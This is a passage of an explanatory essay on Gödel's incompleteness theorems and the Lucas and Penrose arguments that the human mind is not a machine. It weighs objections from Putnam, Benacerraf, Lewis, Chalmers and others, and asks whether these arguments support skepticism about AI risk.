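# Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems, Machine Minds and AI Risk Skepticism

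## What do Gödel's theorems say, and why might they matter for machines?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic about the limits of formal proof. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published them in January 1931. The first theorem states that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for elementary arithmetic, some arithmetical sentence can be neither proved nor disproved from the rules. The second states that the consistency of such a set of rules cannot be proved from the rules themselves. Many mathematicians had expected otherwise. David Hilbert, a leading figure of the day, had assumed in 1928 that the standard axioms of arithmetic were enough to settle every arithmetical question.

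The theorems had no obvious connection to minds or computers until 1936, when the British mathematician Alan Turing defined exactly what a mechanical procedure is. His definition let logicians treat a set of formal rules and a certain kind of computer program as the same thing, so a limit on the rules also applies to the program. Since the 1950s some philosophers and scientists, most prominently J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, have argued that people are not subject to this limit and that the human mind is therefore not a computer. If they are right, there is something no AI system will ever do, and some writers infer that fears about very powerful AI are misplaced.

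### Formal systems and the machines that match them

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules from which one can derive theorems mechanically. A clerk who knew no mathematics could check a proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The list of axioms may be infinite, provided some routine recognizes its members. Peano Arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms. A handful concern zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and the rest are axioms of induction, one for every formula in the system's language. The set theory known as ZFC is much stronger, and is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

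A system "proves" a statement when it contains a derivation ending in that statement. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. An inconsistent system is trivially complete, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. For systems of arithmetic, soundness is stronger than consistency, because a system can prove a false statement without also proving its negation.

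A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program, with no limit on time or memory. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of instructions. Turing based the model on a person calculating with pencil and paper. *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) reconstructs his argument that such a person can recognize only a bounded number of symbol patterns at a glance and can change only what is in view, and that a simple machine can imitate anyone who works within those limits. Gödel's original proof of the incompleteness theorems covered one particular system and its extensions. In a 1963 note, which Sieg quotes, Gödel wrote that Turing's work had supplied a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system, and that because of it the theorems now held for every consistent formal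 system with enough arithmetic.

A formal system can be turned into a machine, and a machine into a formal system. Given a formal system, a programmer can write a program that goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each is a proof, and prints the last line of those that are. Left running forever, the program prints every theorem of the system and nothing else. Conversely, if a machine prints sentences of arithmetic, a complete record of its run up to the moment a sentence appears can serve as the proof of that sentence, because a clerk could check the record step by step. Lucas wrote in 1961 that, given "enough time, paper, and patience", one could write down an analogue of the machine's operations, and that this analogue would be a formal proof (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

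The second direction needs a qualification. In *Penrose is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) points out that a computer can operate by formal rules while its output follows none. He imagines a program that answers any input P by printing "P and not-P". The machine works flawlessly and its internal transitions are consistent, but it prints a string of contradictions. A program that makes mathematical mistakes, detects some of them and retracts them is just as much a Turing machine as one that prints only theorems. Gödel's theorems constrain a program's output only if that output and its logical consequences form a consistent system.

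### The first theorem

In its modern form, the theorem states that if S is a consistent formal system containing a certain minimum of arithmetic, then there is a sentence in the language of S that S neither proves nor disproves.

Each of the conditions is necessary. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for elementary Euclidean geometry. Without the requirement that a mechanical routine can recognize the axioms, one could declare every true sentence of arithmetic an axiom. The resulting system would be consistent and complete, but useless, because nobody has a method for telling what the axioms are.

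Gödel's proof begins by coding formulas as numbers. He assigned a number to each basic symbol, such as 1 to the sign for zero and 3 to the sign *f* for "the successor of", and turned each string of symbols into a single number by using the symbol numbers as powers of successive primes. The string *f*0, which names the number one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the string from its code. Proofs are sequences of formulas, and they receive code numbers too. The claim that a particular sequence proves a particular sentence then becomes a claim about two whole numbers, like "this number divides that one", and S can settle each such claim by calculation.

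The next step produces a sentence that amounts to "I am not provable in S". In the outline that opens his paper, Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, arranges all the formulas that have one blank for a number in a list: R(1), R(2), R(3) and so on. Consider the condition "R(n), with n written into its own blank, is not provable in S". Thanks to the code, this condition is itself a formula of arithmetic with one blank, so it stands somewhere on the list, say in place q. Write q into its blank. The result is a sentence to the effect that R(q), with q in its blank, is not provable in S. But R(q) with q in its blank is that very sentence. Call it G. Written with Prov for "provable in S" and ⌜G⌝ for the code number of G, the outcome is that S proves

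G ↔ not-Prov(⌜G⌝).

Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of S. Reading it as "I am not provable" is a convenient simplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the line above guarantees only that its two sides are true or false together, not that they have the same meaning. G is not viciously circular either, because it refers to a formula by an arithmetical description, and that formula only later turns out to be G.

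Suppose that S proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and S can prove that it does, so S proves Prov(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, S also proves not-G, so S is inconsistent. Hence if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is true exactly when S does not prove it, G is true.

Suppose instead that S proves not-G. Then S proves that some number codes a proof of G. But the last paragraph showed that no number does, and S can prove this separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. So S proves that such a number exists while also ruling out each candidate. This is not a contradiction within S, so Gödel had to exclude it with an extra assumption, which he called ω-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that plain consistency is enough if G is replaced with a different sentence, roughly "for any proof of me there is an earlier disproof".

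The same case shows that a system can be consistent without being sound. If we add not-G to the axioms of a sound system S, the new system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of G in S, and no such proof exists. But the new system is not sound, because not-G is false.

### The second theorem

The first half of that proof used nothing about S except its consistency. It is also a modest piece of reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which the code converts into reasoning about numbers, and S is a system for reasoning about numbers. So S can carry out the argument itself. Let Cons(S) be the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof of "0 = 1" in S. Then S proves

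Cons(S) → G,

that is, "if S is consistent, then G". The second theorem follows in two lines. If S also proved Cons(S), it would prove G. But a consistent S does not prove G, so a consistent S does not prove Cons(S). This theorem needs slightly more arithmetic in S than the first one, and it needs a formula for provability that behaves in the expected way. Gödel only sketched the proof and promised details in a sequel, which he never wrote. The first full version appeared in 1939, in a textbook by Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

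John von Neumann understood the importance of the first theorem almost at once. He heard Gödel mention it in a discussion in Königsberg on 7 September 1930, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had discovered the second theorem. Gödel already had it in the final version of his paper.

The conditional "if S is consistent, then G" is the most important result for the dispute about minds. A machine that prints the theorems of S will eventually print this conditional, but if S is consistent, it will never print "S is consistent" or G on its own. A person who studies the system and concludes that G is true relies on the same conditional, which the machine can also prove, and adds the premise that S is consistent. Lucas and his critics disagree mainly about how the person arrives at that premise.

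There are sometimes good grounds for believing that a system is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano Arithmetic using a stronger form of induction, which runs along an ordering much longer than the ordinary sequence of whole numbers. By the second theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that principle, but many mathematicians find it acceptable. The theorem therefore allows convincing consistency proofs, but they must use assumptions from outside the system, and a doubter can always ask whether those assumptions are consistent too.

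### Turing's version

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that Turing introduced his machines to show that no general method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. The same ideas give a version of incompleteness that uses programs that halt or fail to halt, instead of codes for formulas. Penrose based his argument on this version, and McDermott sets it out compactly.

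We can number all the programs that take one whole number as input, and write C(q, n) for the run of program number q on input n. Some runs halt and others go on forever. For example, one program searches for a whole number that is not the sum of n squares. With n = 3 it halts at 7, but with n = 4 it never halts, because every whole number is a sum of four squares, as Lagrange proved in 1770.

Suppose there is a procedure A for recognizing runs that never halt. It takes two numbers, q and n, and halts to signal that C(q, n) never halts. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that A(q, n) halts only when C(q, n) never halts. A need not catch every case, and it keeps running when it reaches no verdict.

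1. Write a program that takes a number n and runs A(n, n). It has one input, so it is on the list of programs, say as number k. For every n, then, C(k, n) and A(n, n) are the same computation.
2. Let n be k itself. Then C(k, k) and A(k, k) are the same computation.
3. Suppose C(k, k) halts. Then A(k, k) halts, since it is the same computation. But A is sound, so C(k, k) never halts, which contradicts the supposition.
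4. So C(k, k) never halts. Neither, then, does A(k, k), and A never gives the signal.

Program k runs forever on input k, but A cannot report this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can work it out by following the four steps.

The argument depends on A being sound. If A halts on every pair of numbers, then C(k, k) halts, the signal is false, and the construction shows only that A is unsound. A procedure that never halts on anything is useless but sound, so the construction applies to it just as well as to a brilliant one. Adding the pair (k, k) to A as a special case does not help, because the patched procedure is a new program with its own number k′ and its own blind spot.

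The first theorem follows easily from this. Suppose A searches the theorems of a consistent system S for a proof of "C(q, n) never halts", and halts if it finds one. If S contains basic arithmetic, then whenever a computation halts, S can prove that it does by tracing its steps. Since S is consistent, it cannot also prove that the computation never halts, so A is sound. Therefore "C(k, k) never halts" is a true sentence that S does not prove.

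### What the theorems leave open

Unprovability in Gödel's sense is always relative to a system. Popular accounts tend to overstate the result, as in the title of an article by Bischoff (2026), *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*. The sentence G that S cannot prove is a theorem of some other system, trivially so if one adds G to S as an axiom. The extension need not be trivial, since Gödel noted that his undecidable sentences become decidable once one adds further levels of sets, such as classes of classes. The extended system then has a new Gödel sentence of its own, and the process never ends. The popular wording does have some basis, because some arithmetical truths cannot be proved even in ZFC. To prove one of those, a mathematician would need principles that the profession does not yet regard as beyond question.

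The best-known statement that ZFC leaves open, according to Bischoff, is the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. It differs from Gödel's sentence G, whose truth one can infer from the consistency of the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication whether the continuum hypothesis is true, false or neither. Only sentences like G therefore help someone who wants to show that people see truths that machines miss.

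A computer isn't limited to a weak formal system, either. Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach zero. It can't be proved in Peano Arithmetic, but Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using stronger methods. Those methods are available in ZFC, so a program that prints the theorems of ZFC will print Goodstein's theorem.

The theorems are also not about speed, skill or usefulness. They concern what a machine would or would not print given unlimited time, and the sentences that Gödel's proof supplies are enormous formulas of no independent interest. A program that never prints its own Gödel sentence could still, in an afternoon, print every theorem humans have ever published. It could also write software, run a company or design a weapon, none of which consists of deriving theorems from fixed axioms. Nor are the theorems about people, so getting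 from "S does not prove G" to "a human being can do what no machine can" requires further claims about human beings, which need their own support.

Mechanism is the thesis that some Turing machine could do everything a human mind can do, at least in mathematics. Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* defines it similarly, as the view that a human mind amounts, in one sense or another, to a formal theory or a finite computer. An incompleteness argument is any argument against mechanism based on Gödel's or Turing's limiting theorems. The most famous is Lucas's, which relies on the claim that a human can see that a Gödel sentence is true even though the machine cannot prove it.

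AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of human control. AI risk skepticism is doubt that this could happen, or that the possibility deserves serious effort now. Most reasons for this doubt have nothing to do with logic, and some researchers use the halting construction to argue the other side, that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced system. A skeptic who starts from Gödel must argue that machines are limited, that they therefore cannot match us, and that they are therefore no threat. The theorems support the first claim for machines whose output forms a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it. The second requires a working argument from incompleteness that people surpass machines on one peculiar class of arithmetical sentences, and then a reason to extend that conclusion to human ability in general. The third requires that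 a machine that falls short of people in some respect could not do great harm in others.

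## Does Lucas's argument show that the mind is not a machine?

Turing had answered a version of this argument before Lucas published it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. He expected several objections, including one he called the mathematical objection. His own earlier theorem implies that any digital computer in the game, even one with unlimited memory, will fail on some yes-or-no questions. Questions certain to defeat the computer describe a machine that bears a certain simple relation to it and ask whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. The computer will answer wrongly or never answer. The objector adds that the human intellect has no such disability.

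Turing replied that people had only asserted this last part, "without any sort of proof". He admitted that catching a machine out gives us a genuine feeling of superiority, but thought people give wrong answers too often to make much of it. Besides, a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine. Another may answer the question correctly, so "there would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines."

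### The argument of 1961

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to supply the missing proof. His argument has five steps.

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. A machine that models a mind must be able to produce the truths of simple arithmetic, because minds can. It must also be consistent.
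3. S therefore has a Gödel sentence G that S does not prove, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind. Since the same goes for every machine, mechanism is false.

In the first step, Lucas allowed a machine to contain a randomizing device, such as a counter of decaying radium atoms, as long as it chooses only among legitimate moves. He also considered Turing's suggestion that a machine above some critical level of complexity might begin to have ideas of its own. Lucas agreed that this could happen, but said that the result would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and that its builders would have created a mind out of valves and relays. So he never claimed that people cannot build minds. This concession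 doesn't apply to digital computers, because a computer remains a Turing machine however complicated its program becomes.

The fifth step is Lucas's reply to Turing's remark about beating all machines at once. Mechanism requires a single machine that can do everything a mind can do. Lucas therefore describes a game in which the mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may then modify the machine, and Lucas looks for the Gödel sentence of the new one. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a talk from 1990, calls this a schema for constructing disproofs rather than a single knock-down proof. Against a mechanist with a definite machine, he has a hard argument that the mechanist must accept. He describes his claim that he could always produce another such argument for the next machine as "hand-waving", addressed to intelligent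 people who understand the method.

Lucas is right on this point, and Turing's last reply does not answer him. If for every machine there is something a person can do that the machine cannot, then the person is none of those machines, even if each task is easy for some other machine. Turing's first reply is harder to answer, because Lucas's argument now depends on step 4, which has to hold for every machine that might be a model of the mind.

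### How does anyone know that S is consistent?

Lucas (2003) recalls in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, that the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to step 4 when Lucas first tried the argument on him. Putnam published the objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared. The objection was that Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if S is consistent, then G". S proves this too, so a person can outdo S only by knowing that S is consistent.

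It is reasonable to claim to know that a well-studied system like Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but much less reasonable to claim this of a system intricate enough to match a human mind. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* (Rucker, 2020) compares the situation to sharing an office with someone for fifteen years. You become confident that your colleague is consistent, but then one day the colleague starts to say and do completely insane things, and you realize you never knew that they were consistent.

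Lucas's main answer is that the mechanist supplies the premise that the machine is consistent. In 1996 he compared the procedure to Oxford's two rounds of public examinations. In the first round, the mechanist must vouch for the machine's consistency. A machine without this warrant fails, because an inconsistent system proves everything and so resembles no mind. A machine with the warrant fails in the second round, because Lucas now knows that it is consistent, and hence that its Gödel sentence is true. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks, as a trick question, whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent, and if the answer is no, there is a sentence it cannot prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

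This is ingenious, but it gives Lucas a premise that the machine lacks. If we add "S is consistent" to the machine's axioms, it will soon print G, since it already has the conditional. Lucas would say that a machine with a new axiom is a different machine. By the same reasoning, Lucas is different after hearing the mechanist's answer, because he now knows something he did not know before. The trick question needs no special insight either. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, points out that a program could ask it and draw the right conclusion from either reply.

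Krajewski also thinks that the demand for a warrant is circular, an objection he traces to the logician Hao Wang. No program can list all the consistent machines and no others. If one could, a second program could print the Gödel sentence of every machine on the list. All of these sentences are true, so the second program would be consistent and would itself be on the list. It would therefore print its own Gödel sentence, which a consistent machine cannot do. A mechanist who could certify every consistent machine could thus do something no machine can, so demanding this of a mechanist assumes that people are not machines. Lucas replied to Wang that the lack of a general test means only that we cannot always tell whether a machine is consistent, and that often we can. He also needs a warrant only for machines that someone seriously proposes as models of a mind, though these are the machines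 whose consistency is hardest to establish.

In *Satan stultified*, his 1968 reply to his critics, Lucas (2003) tries to make his argument without relying on the mechanist. Putnam had said that "I can see that if S is consistent, then G" does not imply "if S is consistent, then I can see that G". Lucas answered that he can suppose himself to be the machine, assume first that it is inconsistent and then that it is consistent, and work out what follows from each assumption. While assuming that S is consistent, he may conclude that G is true.

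Lucas may draw this conclusion, but only under the assumption. Someone who assumes that a face-down card is red can conclude that it is not black, but can't see that it isn't black, even if the card is in fact red. A machine can reason under the same assumption, so Putnam's objection stands. Lucas can still appeal to his belief that he is consistent, because if he is the machine and he is consistent, then so is the machine. Penrose later built his second argument on the supposition that one is the machine. For Lucas, the appeal raises the question of whether people know that they are consistent.

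### Mistakes or policy?

People often contradict themselves. Lucas argued in 1961 that these contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunctions of a machine. His evidence was that people withdraw one of the statements when they notice a contradiction, and that they are selective about what they assert, whereas an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

Logicians take particular care over consistency, so the history of logic is a good test of this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. W. V. Quine published the first edition of his *Mathematical Logic* in 1940, and Rosser soon derived a contradiction from its axioms as well. Both contradictions followed from principles that an expert had adopted on purpose, not from slips in calculation,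 and such principles are about as close to a set policy as thinking gets. Being selective about what one asserts does not show that one's principles are consistent either. Frege did not assert everything before 1902, because a contradiction has no visible effect until someone finds it.

Quine's system came after Gödel's theorem, so it allows a direct test of step 4. Before Rosser's discovery, a logician who trusted the system could have constructed its Gödel sentence, followed Gödel's reasoning and announced that the sentence was true. The sentence was false, because it states that the system cannot prove it, and an inconsistent system proves everything. Yet the logician would have had the experience Lucas relies on, that of seeing that the sentence is true.

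Lucas knew of such cases. He granted in 1961 that naive set theory had turned out inconsistent and that arithmetic might conceivably do the same. In 1968 he mentioned a system of Quine's that had needed repair, though he gave the name of a different one, *New Foundations*. He answered that nobody tolerates a contradiction once it comes to light, and that a rational person's output is a series of formal systems, each replaced when it fails. In his view, we in a sense decide to be consistent, and we have to assume that we are to think at all. This fairly describes mathematical practice, but step 4 requires us to know that no contradictions are left, and we don't gain that knowledge by resolving to remove them as they turn up.

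A machine can also revise what it accepts. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that accepts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes, as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to contradiction. Lucas replied that the machine must choose its axioms either at random or by rule, and that if it chooses by rule, he can construct a Gödel sentence for it as for any other. This reply is too quick, because Gödel's theorem applies to sentences that a machine never retracts. If a machine can retract sentences, there may be no way to tell which ones it will keep, and those it keeps need not be the theorems of any formal system. Putnam wrote in 1995, in a passage that Krajewski quotes, that programs that can retract statements in this way "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies". People are fallible and correct themselves, so if they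 resemble any machine, they resemble one of this kind.

By 1990 Lucas accepted that his argument "can avail us nothing" against a mechanist who says that people are machines with a contradiction buried so deep that it never surfaces in a lifetime. He thought that such a mechanist had given up on rational argument. This does not follow, because Frege's sound proofs kept their value after a contradiction was found in his system in 1902. Krajewski finds it very implausible that we are hopelessly inconsistent, but he observes that mathematics went on without difficulty in its normal domains when the paradoxes of set theory appeared.

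### A machine that cannot identify its own program

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, Benacerraf (2003) tried to find out what Gödel's theorems imply about mechanism by making every assumption explicit. His derivation concerns a mathematician whose output is defined as everything she can prove, together with all that follows from it by ordinary logic. "Prove" here covers only truths. The derivation runs roughly as follows.

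1. Her output contains only truths, so it is consistent. She can follow this reasoning, so she can prove that any machine whose theorems all lie within her output is consistent.
2. Suppose that three things hold of some machine W. (a) She can prove that W has enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems. (b) She can prove that all of W's theorems lie within her output. (c) W proves everything in her output.
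3. By (b), she can prove that W is consistent. By (a), she can express this as the arithmetical sentence Cons(W).
4. By (c), W proves Cons(W). By the second theorem, W is then inconsistent. But W's theorems lie within her output, which is consistent, so we have a contradiction.

For every machine, therefore, at least one of the three suppositions is false. Lucas rejects (c) and concludes that the mathematician surpasses every machine. Benacerraf replies that one can keep (c) and reject (b) or, less plausibly, (a). The mathematician may be a Turing machine without being able to find out which one. She could even have her own program in front of her, on someone else's computer, and be unable to prove that she can prove everything it proves. One person to whom Benacerraf explained the result concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible, but Benacerraf declined to take sides.

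Lucas made two replies. One was that this kind of mechanism is empty, because telling someone he is a machine without saying which machine tells him nothing. But a claim that something exists can be meaningful and supported by evidence even if nobody can identify the thing. If neuroscientists found that every process in the brain followed computable laws, that would be strong evidence for mechanism, even if nobody could write out the program.

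Lucas's other reply was to charge Benacerraf with ω-inconsistency, which Gödel had to exclude in the second half of his proof. According to Lucas, Benacerraf says that some program is equivalent to Lucas, although for each particular program there is an argument that it is not. If there were such an argument for every program, the position would be untenable, but the argument works against a particular program only if Lucas can establish (a) and (b) for it. Lucas says that he can "check up" on the mechanist's claims and that, if they are true, he will know that they are. Benacerraf denies this, and no general method of inspecting programs would give Lucas this knowledge. Lucas also says that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help him work through an enormous program. They could help him write down its Gödel sentence, which is a routine task, but that would not show that the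 sentence was true.

Benacerraf also objected that even if Lucas wins the game against every machine the mechanist can think of, the mechanist is only human, and perhaps a fairly simple machine, so the victories may show little about machines in general. Lucas answered that he would take on Satan himself, provided that the machines came one at a time and Satan specified each one. This answers the objection about human mechanists, but Lucas still has to know which of Satan's machines are consistent, and for that he has to go back to the trick question.

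### Adding Gödel sentences without end

When Lucas finds a Gödel sentence G₀ that the machine's original system S₀ cannot prove, the mechanist can always add G₀ to the system. Lucas then moves on to G₁, the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and the process repeats with G₂ and so on. The mechanist may instead install a routine that adds all of these sentences at once, which Lucas calls a Gödelizing operator.

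The new system has infinitely many extra axioms, but a finite routine generates them all, so it is still a formal system. It is also sound if S₀ is sound. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to it. Its Gödel sentence is not on the infinite list, because the system proves everything on the list but does not prove this sentence.

Logicians number the stages beyond this point with transfinite ordinals, numbers that mark positions in a sequence that continues after infinitely many steps. The system with the whole list added is stage ω. Adding its Gödel sentence gives stage ω + 1, and repeating this gives ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on. After all of those, the mechanist can again add everything so far, which gives stage ω + ω. The process continues through ω × ω and far beyond.

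Each time the mechanist adds "everything so far", the machine needs a finite rule that describes all the earlier stages. The first few rules are easy to write. But Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no program can supply names for all the ordinals that such rules describe, so from time to time someone has to invent a new kind of name. Nor can any program decide in every case whether a proposed rule describes a genuine sequence of stages. Turing studied these sequences of systems in 1939 and, according to Lucas, attributed the recognition of new ordinals to intuition. Krajewski writes that Turing and later Solomon Feferman showed that the process eventually settles every sentence of the same logical form as G. But the result depends on how one describes the ordinals, so the difficulty moves from proving the sentence to choosing the description.

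In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that this difficulty affects people too. Since no algorithm covers all the stages, each of us will at some point fail to see how to apply Gödel's method to the next system. Lucas replied in 1990 that Hofstadter assumes minds have the same limits as machines, which is the question at issue. He added that Hofstadter misunderstands the game, because the mechanist has to find new names for ordinals, while the mind only has to go one step further than the mechanist's latest machine.

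That second answer is correct for any single round. But the mind's next step is to construct a Gödel sentence for a given program, and this is an algorithm, so a machine can do it too. The statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Judson Webb both made this point. Webb argued that if the anti-mechanist's method is definite enough for us to be sure that it always works, a machine can carry it out, and if it is not that definite, the anti-mechanist has not shown that people can always carry it out.

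Lucas chose the second side of the dilemma. He said in 1996 that when we run out of names for ordinals, we invent new ones by ingenuity rather than by rule, and that we may be confident we can go on. He compared the mechanist who demands a program with a philosopher who will not believe in unobserved objects until someone observes one. A mechanist who accepts only programs as evidence of an ability could never lose the argument, so the comparison has some force. But Lucas has very little evidence of any other kind. No one has continued the process without limit, and someone who succeeds at the first stages may still run out of names later. The series also starts from S₀, so anyone who doubts that S₀ is sound has the same doubt at every later stage.

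The philosopher David Lewis described a gap in Lucas's argument in 1969. He used the name "Lucas arithmetic" for ordinary arithmetic plus all the Gödel sentences that Lucas's method would justify. Lewis accepted that Lucas arithmetic is true and that no Turing machine can produce it. If Lucas could produce all of it, he would not be a machine. But nobody has shown that he can, or even that he can always recognize whether a sentence belongs to it. Lucas replied that he needs only a "small, relevant part" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) of Lucas arithmetic, namely one sentence that the machine in question cannot prove.

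Lewis's objection holds. Lucas needs only one sentence to show that he is not a particular machine, but to refute mechanism he must find the right sentence for every machine that might be equivalent to him and recognize each one as true. The relevant part may be small for each machine, but he cannot know in advance which part it will be.

### Finite and fallible speakers

In a short reply with the same title as Lucas's paper, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so he cannot consistently do so, and the sentence is therefore true. Other people can assert it without contradiction, so Lucas has the same kind of limitation that he finds in machines.

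Lucas's general answer to critics of this sort was that he had never claimed to be better than machines in every respect, only different from each of them. This is an adequate defence of his argument, since Whiteley's sentence is not about arithmetic and does not show that any step in the argument is false. But the sentence removes much of the argument's intuitive appeal. Whiteley can assert something that Lucas cannot, and no one infers that the two men have different kinds of mind. Similarly, a machine's inability to print G does not by itself show that it differs in kind from people who can see that G is true.

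Other critics objected that Lucas was not talking about real people. David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a person says and writes only a finite amount, all of which a machine could reproduce after the person's death. Lucas replied that a machine may copy a dead Lucas, but the question is whether it can copy a living one, who "can do many different things" that he has not yet done. Lucas has the stronger argument here, because a trivial program can output any finite list of sentences. If only past output mattered, mechanism would be true but uninteresting.

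One problem with this reply is that the Lucas who could construct the Gödel sentence of any machine, however large, is an idealized mathematician with no limits on time, memory or lifespan. We know how actual people reason in the time they have, and we know that they make mistakes, but no one can learn by introspection whether an unlimited version of one of them would stay consistent forever.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1972 that people do not go around producing theorems in a uniform vocabulary. They joke, make slips of the tongue and "utter all kinds of nonsense and contradictions". Lucas answered that a machine that represents a person must represent the person's arithmetic, among other things, and that a machine that cannot pass a school mathematics examination is a poor model of a graduate. This is reasonable, but graduates pass examinations with mistakes in their papers, so passing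 does not require a consistent set of theorems.

Dennett and Hofstadter also said that Lucas had confused a machine's basic operations with the output that is supposed to represent a mind. Lucas replied that he could describe the machine at either level, because a compiler translates exactly between a programming language and machine code. But both of those describe the program, and they differ from the statements about numbers that the program outputs, as in McDermott's example. Turing had drawn the necessary distinction in 1950, between errors of functioning, in which a machine departs from its design, and errors of conclusion, in which it works as designed but produces something false. Lucas ignores this distinction in step 1 of his argument.

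## Does Penrose's later version repair the argument?

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived Lucas's idea in a popular book, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and defended it at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book contains a new argument, Penrose's second argument, which does not require anyone to look at a complicated machine and see that it is consistent. It therefore avoids the most damaging objection to Lucas. The journal *Psyche* ran a symposium of nine commentaries on *Shadows*, and Penrose replied to them in January 1996.

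### The argument of 1989

The 1989 version rests on Turing's theorem. Suppose that mathematicians use a procedure A to find out which computations never halt, and that they know A is sound. Turing's construction then lets them identify a computation that never halts, although A cannot establish this, so A is not their whole method. Penrose (1996) calls this the "bare" argument. In *Shadows* he concludes only that human mathematicians do not ascertain truth by "a knowably sound algorithm".

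Horsten (2005) notes in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* that the reasoner in this argument is the mathematical community, whereas Lucas had an ideal individual in mind. The change is meant to address Benacerraf's point that a mathematician may be unable to identify her own program. Mathematicians teach one another their methods of proof, and Penrose thinks these shared methods should all be knowable, even though nobody expects to read a personal algorithm off their own brain.

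None of the nine commentators disputed Penrose's conclusion as he had worded it, which he took as a sign of progress, but they did not think it threatened mechanism. The philosopher Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that if our reasoning matched some sound formal system F, the second theorem would lead us to expect that we could not see that F is sound. The word "knowably" makes Penrose's conclusion true, but it also limits the conclusion to systems we could know to be sound, so our reasoning could still match a sound system like F.

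Much of *Shadows* therefore tries to show that we could not be running an algorithm whose soundness is hidden from us. In one attempt, Penrose argues that we could see that each axiom of F is true, and that we would hardly reason by rules we found dubious, so we could see that F is sound. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a brain contains no list of axioms. Logicians can convert any program that accepts sentences into axioms and rules with the same consequences, but one of the "rules" may be as complicated as the original program, and we would have no more insight into it.

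Penrose also asks where such an algorithm could have come from. Mathematicians can recognize truths that standard set theory does not prove, and this ability was no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection favored a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is non-computational. But a general capacity to learn and reason could equally be computational, and its usefulness to our ancestors is no evidence either way.

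If engineers had built the algorithm, they would at least know the procedure that produced it. Penrose imagines robots that emerge from neural networks, genetic algorithms and simulated environments, and that mark their most secure mathematical assertions with a star. In principle we could run the whole process on a computer, collect the starred sentences and so obtain the formal system behind the robots. To remove occasional errors, we would simulate every possible version of the robots and let the majority decide. McDermott replies that a mathematician may have become interested in the subject because of a beloved third-grade teacher, so the simulation has to include the teacher, and eventually everything else. We would be simulating billions of universes, with no reason to believe that every starred sentence in them was true. Penrose complained that McDermott had ignored his argument that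 only finitely many starred sentences matter, so that errors could escape every computable check only by a kind of conspiracy. I think this misses the difficulty that a finite list can be free of errors without anyone being able to tell.

### Supposing that I am F

The second argument uses none of this machinery. "I am F" is short for the claim that the formal system F captures every humanly accessible method of mathematical proof. Penrose's 1996 version of the argument runs roughly as follows.

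1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, the axiom is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound.
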